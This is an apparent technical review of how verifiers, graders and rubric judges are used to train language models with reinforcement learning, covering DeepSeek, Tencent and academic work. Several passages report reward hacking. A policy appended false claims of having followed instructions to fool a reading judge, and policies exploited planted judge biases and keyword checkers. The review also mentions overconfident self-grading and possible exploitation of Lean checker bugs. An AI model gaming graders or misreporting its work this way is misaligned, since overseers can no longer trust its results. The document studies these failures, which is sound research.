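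The test is less informative about why the models failed, because an over-strict checker lowers scores just as a hard task does. Stronger models scored higher, which suggests that much of the difficulty was real, since broken checkers would tend to hurt all models alike. But the 18% of tasks that GPT-5 never solved could still include many faulty ones, and DeepSeek reports no human inspection of the sample.

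### Whether the training carries over

To test transfer, DeepSeek took V3.2 after fine-tuning but before its main reinforcement learning, and trained it only on the generated general tasks, with long reasoning switched off. Scores rose substantially on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and on MCP-Mark and MCP-Universe, which test the use of outside software through a common standard for connecting models to tools. DeepSeek says it had not used any of the three benchmarks' environments or tools in its reinforcement learning.

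DeepSeek compared the resulting model with the fine-tuned model it started from and with V3.2-Exp, whose reinforcement learning for agents had covered only search and code. Training on search and code did not improve scores on these three benchmarks. This is good evidence that training on the generated tasks added something useful that training in the real environments hadn't.

The comparison with V3.2-Exp isn't controlled, because the two models may have differed in their earlier fine-tuning. Training the same checkpoint on an equal number of search tasks would be a cleaner comparison. DeepSeek also reports no run on human-written tool-use tasks, so the test can't show whether generated tasks are as good. The starting model had already learned from the outputs of specialist models, including one trained for general agent work, which could have made the new tasks easier to learn from.

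The final model was trained on all four kinds of task, along with mathematics, programming and general requests. It scored 80.3% on τ²-bench (GPT-5 scored 80.2%), 45.9% on MCP-Universe (GPT-5 47.9%) and 38.0% on MCP-Mark (GPT-5 50.9%). A run without the 4,417 general tasks would show how much the generated environments contributed to these scores.

Results elsewhere are mixed. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* (Zhang, 2026) reviews about a dozen systems that generate environments. In Endless Terminals, training on generated command-line tasks greatly improved scores on similar generated tasks but hardly helped on a human-written benchmark, unless the model had first learned the agent's format from examples. In Agent-World, the average score roughly doubled with the first few hundred environments and then levelled off. As in RLVE-Gym and SCALER, adding environments eventually stops helping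 if they exercise the same skills.

### Testing a grader from both ends

Later systems check their graders more thoroughly. *UI-Mate* (2026), from Tencent, trains agents that operate a desktop by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. One model sets up the applications and files and produces a reference end state, with the task completed. Another writes the grader from the task's description, without seeing how the first model reached that end state. The grader must satisfy

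R(starting state) = 0 and R(reference end state) = 1

Suppose the task is to save the March sales figures as a PDF in an empty folder called Reports. A grader that only checks for a PDF in the folder meets both conditions, but it would also accept February's figures or a blank page. A grader that checks for a file called march.pdf also meets them, but it would reject a correct file called march-sales.pdf. The conditions miss these errors because each tests the grader on only one state of the computer, and an agent can produce many others.

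Tencent therefore also tests whether the grader rejects a correct result altered to contain a plausible mistake, such as the February file, and accepts a different legitimate way of completing the task. A language model audited graders that had passed the two original conditions and flagged about 18% as inconsistent with their instructions. Of these, 40% were too strict, 23% made meaningless checks, and 19% checked the wrong thing. The audit may have missed faults that language models tend to overlook. Tencent sends flagged tasks for repair because discarding them would remove many of the hardest ones.

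The 27-billion-parameter UI-Mate model scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a standard desktop benchmark, compared with 52.5% for the Qwen model it started from. Its score on WindowsAgentArena rose from 47.1% to 66.2%. It completed 41.0% of Tencent's own set of long office tasks, up from 23.3%, while GPT-5.6-Sol completed 71.0%. Tencent first fine-tuned the model on successful agent runs and on recordings of people at work, so reinforcement learning on generated tasks accounts for only part of these gains.

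### Copied websites

In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding agent copy real websites from screenshots. Their system, VeriEnv, built 149 sites with working databases and wrote 7,400 tasks for them. A copy took 83 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, compared with about $20,000 for a simple replica built by people. Copying failed for 39 of 136 sites, most often because the set-up was incomplete.

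Each task comes with a program that queries the site's database. For example, if the task is to find the cheapest apartment in Columbus, Ohio, the program runs the search and stores the name and price as the answer. The researchers then fine-tuned two small models on attempts that passed the checks. This method is simpler than RLVR because it doesn't train on failed attempts. On WebArena-Lite, whose sites were not in the training set, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 7.9% to 13.9% and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 3.0% to 12.7%. On a benchmark of real websites, the Qwen model rose from 13.2% to 20.5% and the Llama model from 11.4% to 24.6%.

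These are useful gains from low starting points, and they came despite unreliable graders. Four graduate students inspected 30 sampled tasks and found that 90% could be completed as described, but the grader was correct only 76% of the time. The most common cause of error was that resetting a site's database filled it with different random data, so the stored answer no longer applied. Chae and colleagues stress that their graders are deterministic and don't rely on a language model's judgment. That makes mistakes easier to find and reproduce, but a grader with the wrong stored answer will be wrong every time.

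### Exploring before setting a task

In DeepSeek's workflow and in VeriEnv, the model that writes tasks doesn't learn from the results. *Explorer-Zero* (Liu, Belli and colleagues, October 2026) trains this model, the proposer, along with the solver. The proposer explores an existing environment, states a task and then carries it out. It can mark subtasks as complete as it works, and the training program saves the state of the environment each time. The final state becomes the standard for grading the whole task.

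In AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and office apps, the proposer might find an unpaid share of a bill, pay it, and tick the reminder off a to-do list. The solver gets the task description and the apps in their original state. It earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the apps in the same state as the proposer did. If it pays the bill but forgets the reminder, it earns ½ for completing one of two subtasks. A group in which no rollout completes the whole task can therefore still provide a training signal, if some rollouts complete more subtasks than others.

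The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, with bonuses for subtasks and varied actions. Every task is achievable because the proposer has just done it. The proposer also has the easier job, since it can see what is possible before choosing a goal, while the solver has to reach a fixed goal.

| Environment | Model size | Untrained | Self-play | Human-written tasks | Self-play, then human-written |
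|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 4B | 17.1% | 85.1% | 95.7% | 98.6% |
| ScienceWorld (school science in text) | 4B | 7.0% | 42.9% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| AppWorld | 30B | 25.2% | 59.7% | 62.7% | 69.2% |

On AppWorld, self-play came within 3 points of training on the full set of human-written tasks. Exploration and subtasks both mattered. A proposer that wrote tasks without exploring reached 29.5%, and one that explored but had no subtasks reached 45.8%. The last column is harder to interpret because those runs had 200 steps of self-play in addition to training on human-written tasks, and the extra training may account for some of the gain.

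Liu and colleagues automate task writing, but people built the three environments. AppWorld's data alone took five months of human work to create. Explorer-Zero's solver also trains in the same apps that the benchmark uses, so its scores are evidence that it learned an environment well, but not that its skills transfer to new software, which is what DeepSeek tested.

Comparing states can also misgrade solvers. If the task is to invite a colleague to lunch and the proposer wrote "Lunch at one?", a strict comparison would reject a solver that wrote "Are you free for lunch at one?". If the proposer pays the wrong person but describes the task as paying the right one, only a solver that repeats the mistake gets the full reward.

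### What a check inside the simulation can't show

All of these checks compare parts of a generated task with one another. They can show that the solution, grader and database are consistent, but not that the grader captures what the user meant, because none of those parts records it. For example, the request for a trip to Hangzhou doesn't mention travel time, so a grader that enforces only the stated conditions could reward an impractical plan that puts the user at opposite ends of China on consecutive days.

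A separate problem is that simulated tools may not fail the way real ones do. Suppose a simulated shop has a refund tool that changes an order's status to "refunded" at once. A real payment service might time out after the money has moved, and an agent that tries again would pay the customer twice. The simulated tool never times out, so training can't penalize retrying after a timeout. The grader can't reveal the problem either, because it reads the same simulated database.

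Some early systems used a language model to simulate the tool, and its results could contradict earlier ones. Keeping the data in a real database prevents these contradictions. *EnvFactory* (2026) goes further by basing its tools on real online resources. Even so, Zhang considers the gap between generated and real software a largely unsolved problem, citing logins, usage limits and data formats that change without notice.

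Tencent found that realistic files also matter. Files that a language model generated for office tasks tended to be short and uniform, while real ones were about six times as large and had irrelevant columns and merged headings. Agents took an average of 58 steps with real files and 39 with generated ones. Using real files is one of the easier improvements, since people have already published millions of them, but it doesn't make the applications themselves more realistic.

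The most direct test of a simulated tool is to run the same agent with the real one and compare the results. This is practical for web search, where DeepSeek already used real tools. It is less practical for payments, medical records or other people's email, because mistakes there have real consequences, which is why developers wanted simulations.

### What DeepSeek has built since

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) kept most of V3.2's training method. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialists with reinforcement learning, then trained a single model to match the specialists' probabilities for each token on its own attempts. It also built a platform for agents' tasks that can keep hundreds of thousands of sandboxes open at once. The largest V4 model scored 51.8% on Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks across many applications, compared with 35.2% for V3.2. That model is also more than twice V3.2's size,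 so the improvement can't be credited to its training tasks alone.

The next report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026), put more weight on generated tasks. It states that post-training involved no new algorithms and that all the substantive changes were in the data. DeepSeek built large automated pipelines to generate tasks and environments, and steadily increased the number of tasks and rollouts. The model matches leading closed models on several agent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, but trails much larger models on scientific tasks that require expert knowledge.

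University researchers have taken a similar approach. *QUEST* (2026) used only generated tasks to train agents to research questions online and write cited reports. Its 35-billion-parameter model had the best overall results among recent open-weight agents on eight benchmarks.

Neither result isolates the value of generated environments, because V4.1-Flash also had a new architecture and 45 trillion tokens of pretraining, and QUEST combined reinforcement learning with two earlier stages of training. Both results do show that developers now rely on generated tasks to train capable agents. DeepSeek's remaining weakness on expert scientific work could be due to the model's smaller size, or to the difficulty of generating tasks that require knowledge the generating model lacks.

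## DeepSeekMath-V2: a language model that grades proofs

A request for a travel plan leaves out things the user cares about, so a grader can follow the request exactly and still reward a bad plan. Mathematical proofs don't have this problem, because their validity doesn't depend on what anyone wants. But people write most proofs in ordinary language, and no simple program can check those. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade such proofs, then used its grades to train a model that writes them. DeepSeek released the result in November 2025.

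### Why final answers aren't enough

Suppose a model is asked to prove that √2 is irrational. The question already states the conclusion, so every attempt ends in the same line. A grader that checks only that line gives every rollout the same reward, and the policy learns nothing. Problems with a numerical answer do provide a training signal, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the argument is valid. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs and, when grading proofs, often pass ones with obvious flaws.

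### Training the grader and checking its criticisms

DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems that ask for a proof, mostly from olympiads and similar contests. One of its existing models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds, and mathematical experts scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or gaps got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The paper doesn't report how many proofs the experts scored, so the amount of human work is unknown.

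The grader reads a problem and a proof, but no reference solution, then lists the faults it finds and gives a score. Its reward is 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the experts' score and s′ is its own. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the grader gives it 0, the reward is 0.5.

With only three possible scores, a grader can easily give the right score for the wrong reason. If the experts gave a proof 0, the grader gets full reward for a 0 even if the error it describes doesn't exist. DeepSeek therefore had experts score the grader's written criticisms too, and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the faults are real and justify the score. The grader's reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so inventing a fault can reduce the reward to zero.

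After this change, the meta-verifier's average quality score for the grader's analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's own scores stayed as accurate as before. But the grader had just been trained to get high scores from the meta-verifier, so some of the improvement may be specific to that model. Expert ratings of the analyses before and after the change would show how much they really improved, but the paper doesn't give any.

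### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The proof writer starts from the grader's weights. It writes a proof and then grades its own work in the same format. DeepSeek added the second step because a model asked to do both at once tended to declare its proof correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. The writer's reward is

0.76 × (grader's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of self-score) × (quality of self-analysis)

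Accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the two scores. If the written self-analysis gets full marks for quality, the rewards work out as follows:

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer that can't fix its proof therefore does better to admit the flaw than to claim the proof is correct. The best strategy is to find and fix as many flaws as possible before finishing.

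However, "accuracy" here means agreement with the grader. If the grader misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a writer that also misses the flaw receives a reward of 1.00, while a writer that notices it and scores its own proof 0 receives 0.76. The reward therefore penalizes honest self-grading when the grader is wrong.

### How extra grading replaces experts

As the writer improves, its mistakes become subtler and the grader misses more of them. The grader needs to train on these harder proofs, but they need labels. DeepSeek at first ran the grader several times on each proof to point experts to possible faults, then found that it could label the proofs without experts.

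For each new proof, the grader writes many independent analyses. When an analysis reports a fault, the model checks that analysis several times and accepts it only if a majority of the checks confirm it. If the model accepts enough of the analyses that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no reported fault is confirmed, the label is 1. DeepSeek discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

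Suppose a single grading has a 10% chance of spotting a subtle flaw. With 64 gradings, the chance that at least one spots it is 99.9%. If one confirmed criticism is enough to set the label, the grader trains on a label that a single grading would get wrong 90% of the time. AlphaZero's network learned from its own search in much the same way. In the last two rounds of training, these automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

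The hope is that a better grader will train a better writer, whose harder proofs will then train a better grader. R-Zero also turned extra sampling into labels, and its accuracy collapsed. DeepSeek's scheme may do better, partly because a few confirmed criticisms can outweigh dozens of approvals, whereas R-Zero adopted whichever answer was most popular. Checking a specific criticism, such as "this step divides by a number that could be zero", is also easier than finding the fault. DeepSeek's graders had also learned from experts before they began to label proofs alone.

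### Competition results

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used the finished model both to write proofs and to grade them. It began with 64 proofs of each problem and graded each one 64 times. In each round, it took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses from its gradings, and wrote a revised proof from every pair. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 gradings, or after 16 rounds. The limit is therefore about 8,000 revised proofs and half a million gradings per problem.

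Mathematical experts then graded the highest-scoring proofs:

| Contest | Problems fully solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024 (US and Canadian undergraduates) | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The first two scores are at gold-medal level. The Putnam score was 118 out of 120, and the best human contestant got 90.

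These results are also the paper's best evidence about the grader. The proofs of all 20 solved problems had passed all 64 gradings, and on the other problems the model usually identified real faults in its own work. The paper reports that the model also beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on DeepSeek's own set of 91 problems, but DeepSeek's grader marked those proofs, which gives an advantage to a model trained to satisfy it.

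### Errors that every copy shares

Repeated grading helps only if each grading has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. If the chance is 1%, 64 gradings find it 47% of the time. If the model consistently treats a false lemma as true, the chance may be closer to 0.01%, and 64 gradings find the error less than 1% of the time. The proof then gets a label of 1, which trains the grader to accept the lemma and the writer to use it. In DeepSeek's method the grader and writer are especially likely to share such errors, because each starts from the other's weights or from a mixture of the two.

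Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) also rely on repeated grading in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*. They had GPT-5.6-luna review each solution eight times with a reference solution available, and accepted it only if no review found a substantive error. Suppose half of the solutions are flawed and each review misses half of the flawed ones. Then about 0.4% of the accepted solutions are flawed if the reviews miss them independently, but a third are if all eight reviews miss the same ones.

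DeepSeek's loop relies on the experts' original scores, but those scores cover mistakes that an older model made. They may not help with new kinds of mistake that appear only once the proof-writing model is much better. A cheap safeguard would be to have experts read a small sample of the proofs that pass every check, since any remaining errors would be in those proofs. DeepSeek's unspecified "quality checks" may have included something like this.

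### How well other models grade proofs

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models as graders on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They planted errors in correct solutions and had experts grade the results from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 when given a reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached only 0.53 without them. Kimi K2.5 gave over two points too many on average, which would make it a poor source of rewards.

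DeepSeek's grader has to work without a reference solution, so the lower figure is the more relevant one. But these models were only prompted to grade, whereas DeepSeek trained its grader to do it. Awarding partial credit for planted errors is also harder than separating sound proofs from unsound ones. Asking a model 16 times and taking the most common grade improved agreement by only about 5%, though the low randomness in sampling probably limited the benefit.

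Pass-or-fail decisions are easier, at least with an answer key. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave three cheap models a correct proof and a marking guide for each problem. Two of them agreed with human decisions about as often as leading models did. When a proof had to pass all three, 85.5% of the proofs that passed deserved to, so about one pass in seven was wrong. Many wrong passes are tolerable in a benchmark because they average out, but in training the policy would learn to produce more of them.

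### What Lean can and can't certify

A proof checked in Lean, which the self-play provers used, is almost certainly correct, but the statement it proves may not be the intended one. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the coded statement is false.

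An accidentally trivial statement does more harm than a false one, because the prover is rewarded for a trivial proof, whereas a false statement only wastes its attempts. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) discusses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. Swapping two phrases turns this into the claim that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as large, which is true because we can choose the same point. Such errors are frequent. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) found that the share of one agent's translations that Lean accepted was 29.5 percentage points higher than the share that also passed a check on meaning. People confirmed that 23.8 of those points were real translation errors.

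If a model translated written proofs into Lean so that Lean could replace DeepSeek's grader, the model might correct errors in the proofs as it translated them. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of a true theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so the Lean proof's validity did not show that the written proof was correct.

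*LeanSide* (2026) measured this in students' work. Experts judged that the system had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as leaving out a matrix transpose, and the system corrected it because Lean wouldn't otherwise accept the code. A grader with this fault gives credit for errors it should catch. Lean can certify that a theorem is true, but a human or language model still has to read a written argument for it to judge whether the argument is sound.

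### Formal checking in the major proofs of 2026

When AI systems began to prove famous conjectures in 2026, mathematicians relied on Lean rather than model graders to confirm the biggest results. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the formal statement, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly this statement, and several independent programs rechecked the proof.

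Other statements are harder to check. Axiom used AI to produce a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important definitions. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in around 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The three papers retracted so far, all because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

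Lean's proof checker has had bugs too. AI agents proved very good at finding them, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). A bug that lets through a false proof would be a serious problem in reinforcement learning, because a policy that stumbled on it would be rewarded for using it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports not yet having seen an agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked. Lean now includes a checker that Claude wrote under close human supervision, with a proof that the checker is consistent if standard set theory is. Models can therefore write even a very strict verifier when what it must do is exactly defined.

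Formalisation has also become much faster. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took about 20 years of human work and half a million lines. In 2026, Anthropic's models produced 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. At that speed, provers could train on much more of mathematics with Lean as the grader, but they may learn to write unreadable proofs. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released no paper with the Riemann proof because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Lean checks only whether a proof is valid, so training a prover to explain its ideas as well requires a grader that can assess the explanation.

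## DeepSeek-V4 and rubric rewards: grading work that has no answer key

Many tasks have no answer key, such as explaining a proof well, advising a patient or summarising a week of reading. Developers have usually trained models on such work with the reward models used in RLHF.

For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek dropped these reward models. It prepared tasks with rubrics (written lists of criteria) and had a language model reason about each attempt before scoring it. The judge is the same network as the policy, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to train it both to do the tasks and to judge attempts at them. *DeepSeek-V4* claims that scoring becomes "highly robust" because the judge can draw on the model's full reasoning ability, and that performance improved with only a small, varied set of human annotations.

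The paragraph that describes the method contains no numbers, so it leaves out the judge's accuracy and the number of annotations. It also doesn't compare the judge with an RLHF reward model or specify what reward the network gets for judging, though agreement with the human annotations is the obvious candidate.

Using one network as both policy and judge could help the judge improve along with the policy. In one of the 58 studies of grader error reviewed in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a verifier without reference answers caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. A judge that improves with the policy might avoid this decline, but it can also share the policy's mistakes, as DeepSeekMath-V2's proof grader could. DeepSeek could measure which effect is larger by comparing the judge's scores with experts' scores on the policy's responses at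 the start and end of training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting error rates this way in every RLVR experiment.

### From a list of criteria to a reward

The usual rubric reward, as Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, describe it, adds up the scores for the criteria, each multiplied by a weight. Dividing by the total weight gives a weighted average:

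r(x, y) = Σ w_k · s_k(x, y) / Σ w_k

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, w_k is the weight of criterion k, and s_k is the judge's score for that criterion, from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone asks whether their father, who takes the blood thinner warfarin, can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. Answer A warns against it. Answer B says that an occasional tablet is fine, though paracetamol would be gentler.

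| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.75** | **0.58** |

The judge has scored every criterion correctly, but the dangerous answer, B, still gets more than half the marks. If two other attempts in the group score 0.33 and 0.25, the group mean is 0.48. B scores above that mean, so GRPO will make it more likely.

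Some methods stop minor strengths from making up for a serious fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks some criteria as essential. The reward is 0 if a response fails one of them or only partly meets two. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) divides criteria into hard rules, which a response either meets or doesn't, and principles, which it meets to some degree. A response that meets more hard rules always gets the higher reward, and principles only rank responses that meet the same number. If the bleeding warning is an essential criterion or the only hard rule, answer A beats answer B whatever else they contain.

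Partial credit also leaves fewer groups of rollouts without a training signal. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Rollouts received different rewards in only 6.5% of groups under a pass-or-fail reward, compared with 44% under a graded reward that combined search results and a rubric.

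### Who writes the criteria

A doctor knows that the bleeding warning matters more than plain language, and roughly how much more. But experts can't write a rubric for each of the many thousands of prompts in a training run. Bansal and colleagues needed only about 100 expert-graded examples. The experts explained why some rewritten queries worked better than others, and the researchers turned these explanations into four weighted criteria, which a judge applied to a training set of 79,000 questions. The trained model found up to 6% more of the relevant material in its top three results than models trained with pass-or-fail rewards. The researchers measured this gain from search results, so it doesn't depend on the judge's opinion. But part of the gain may come from the finer-grained search score rather than the experts' criteria.

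One rubric was enough because all the tasks were of the same kind. A general assistant needs different criteria for a medical question and a wedding speech, so developers have language models write a rubric for each prompt. These rubrics overlap only partly with experts' rubrics. Liu and Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write criteria from the user's request alone. On chat prompts, 37.5% of its criteria matched one that an expert had written, and it found 31.1% of the experts' criteria. On prompts with explicit instructions, both figures were just under 50%. Two earlier rubric writers, which had learned by comparing good and bad responses, did worse. Comparing responses can fail to reveal a requirement that all of them miss.

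Unnecessary criteria also do harm. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is Canberra. The rubric has three equally weighted criteria, one for the correct answer and two for style. A plain "Canberra" scores one third, while a wrong answer in the preferred style scores two thirds.

Evolving rubrics are meant to fix such faults automatically. A model proposes a new criterion, and the system keeps it only if it seems to improve responses. To test this, Yang and colleagues have a model write a response that meets the criterion, then edit it as little as possible so that it doesn't. Another model compares the two. This test alone can let bad criteria through. For example, if the criterion is to check a multiple-choice answer in two separate steps, the edit may delete all the reasoning, and the original will look better simply because it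 still has some. A second test therefore starts with a strong response that doesn't meet the criterion and edits it so that it does. If the response gets no better, the system rejects the criterion.

Reading responses written to satisfy a rubric reveals faults that are hard to see in the rubric itself. Yang and colleagues added a plausible but harmful criterion to HealthBench rubrics, which physicians had written for medical conversations. DeepSeek-V4-Flash identified the better rubric 40% of the time from the text alone and 91% of the time from responses written to satisfy each one. Bailey and colleagues had improved their theorem-scoring guide in a similar way, but they read the outputs themselves. When a model compares the responses instead, the criteria evolve towards the kind of response that model picks.

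Liu and Wang found that optimising a model to write rubrics can make its rubrics worse. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model when its rubric scored a preferred response above a rejected one. Average accuracy on such comparisons rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but the share of criteria matching an expert's fell from 37.5% to 29.3% on chat prompts, and from 48.3% to 39.0% on prompts with explicit instructions. A tie earned no reward, so the model wrote fewer yes-or-no rules and more graded principles, which rarely produce ties. It replaced specific requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish, with general qualities such as accuracy.

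### Whether rubric rewards improve the policy

Later work most often starts from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal and colleagues, 2025). The paper used a judge to score responses against a rubric specific to each prompt and trained the policy with GRPO. Bansal and colleagues cite it as evidence that weighted rubrics work better than asking a judge for one overall score. It also helps if the rubric writer has seen reference answers. In HealthBench results that Gupta and Joshi cite, a policy scored 35.9 when the writer had seen them and 32.0 when it hadn't. However, HealthBench uses a language model to apply physicians' criteria, and that model may miss the same faults as the training judge.

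Liu and Wang provide a more independent test. Their judge can run Python to check anything a program can count, such as a word limit, and it decides the rest by reading. In one example, the user wants the letter p to appear at least 15 times, and one response has 16 while the other has 13. The judge counted with a program and chose correctly in all six runs, while a judge that only read the responses chose wrongly every time.

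They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using rewards from different judges. Programs score the first two benchmarks in the table, and a language model scores the third.

| Source of the reward | IFEval | MulDimIF | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.0 | 51.7 | 52.9 |
| Rubric-RM, reads only | 80.0 | 51.3 | 56.0 |
| Rubric-ARM, reads only | 73.8 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
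| Judge with Python | 81.1 | 58.7 | 52.5 |
| Judge with Python, rubric writer trained further | 80.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 |

The policy trained with Rubric-ARM scores highest with the language model judge and lowest with the programs. It learned to end some responses by explicitly claiming to have followed the instructions, which it did in 56 of its 541 responses on IFEval, compared with one for the starting model. Such a claim may persuade a judge that only reads the response, but it doesn't affect a program that counts words. The judges also differ in size, training and method of comparison, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of running code, but it does show how misleading a result can be when the evaluator is another language model.

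A different evaluator doesn't always solve this. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained with judges that reason at length before scoring. These policies reached an 89.6% win rate in creative writing on a later version of Arena-Hard, but with responses that also fooled the stronger model used as an independent check.

Yu and colleagues tested rubrics on questions about images, where many details have a definite answer. For each such criterion, one model extracts the relevant value from the response and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it instead of reporting what the response contains. A judge grades only the remaining criteria. It isn't shown the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer and give credit for something the response never mentions. Across three training sets, this method raised a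 30-billion-parameter model's average on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than ordinary RLVR did. The gain is modest but useful. Because these questions already had answer keys, it is better evidence that rubrics can add to a verifier than that they can replace one.

Even an accurate judge can't correct a poor rubric. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the policy kept gaining credit for new criteria during training. With a weak medical judge, the undeserved share of that new credit grew from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet when other judges compared responses without a rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts, even though the trained policy had met more of the criteria.

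### Random errors and errors that training can exploit

A judge can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, if its errors are random. Let a be the probability that it passes a wrong response and b the probability that it fails a right one. On average, a right response then earns 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. The difference between them is

J = 1 − a − b

If a is 10% and b is 20%, right responses earn 0.8 on average, wrong ones earn 0.1, and J is 0.7. A smaller J slows learning. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below 0, wrong responses earn more on average than right ones.

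Experiments broadly agree. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's training questions (J = 0.2). The model's MATH-500 score still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. It learned nothing when half the rewards were reversed, so the gain didn't come from training on just any reward. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed with only 30% reversed. In programming, accepting bad code did more damage than rejecting good code at the same J.

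Random errors do limited harm because the policy can't learn to trigger them. Suppose one judge passes 5% of bad medical answers at random. Another passes every bad answer that mentions an official guideline, and 5% of bad answers happen to mention one. Both judges would have the same error rate in a test before training. During training, however, the policy can increase its reward from the second judge by mentioning a guideline in every answer, while it can increase its reward from the first only by giving better advice.

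In a controlled arithmetic experiment in Gupta and Joshi's review, training with a checker that accepted any response containing a particular word reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the checker accepted the word only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it, because using the word offered too little advantage over solving the problem. In another study, researchers planted eight biases in a judge, and policies found six of them within 68 to 478 training steps. Unplanned weaknesses can be just as damaging. With one pass-or-fail judge, five of ten maths runs collapsed, mostly into responses with no content.

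Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward can rise while correctness falls. They assume that the verifier accepts every right response but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of responses it accepts, and q the share of those that are wrong. The share of all responses that are correct is then p(1 − q), which falls when

p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

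For example, suppose p rises from 0.60 to 0.62 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.35. The average reward goes up by two points, but the correct share falls from 42% to 40%.

This process can reinforce itself, because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to their share of accepted responses. In a simple simulation, correctness rose throughout when 10% of accepted responses were wrong at the start. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

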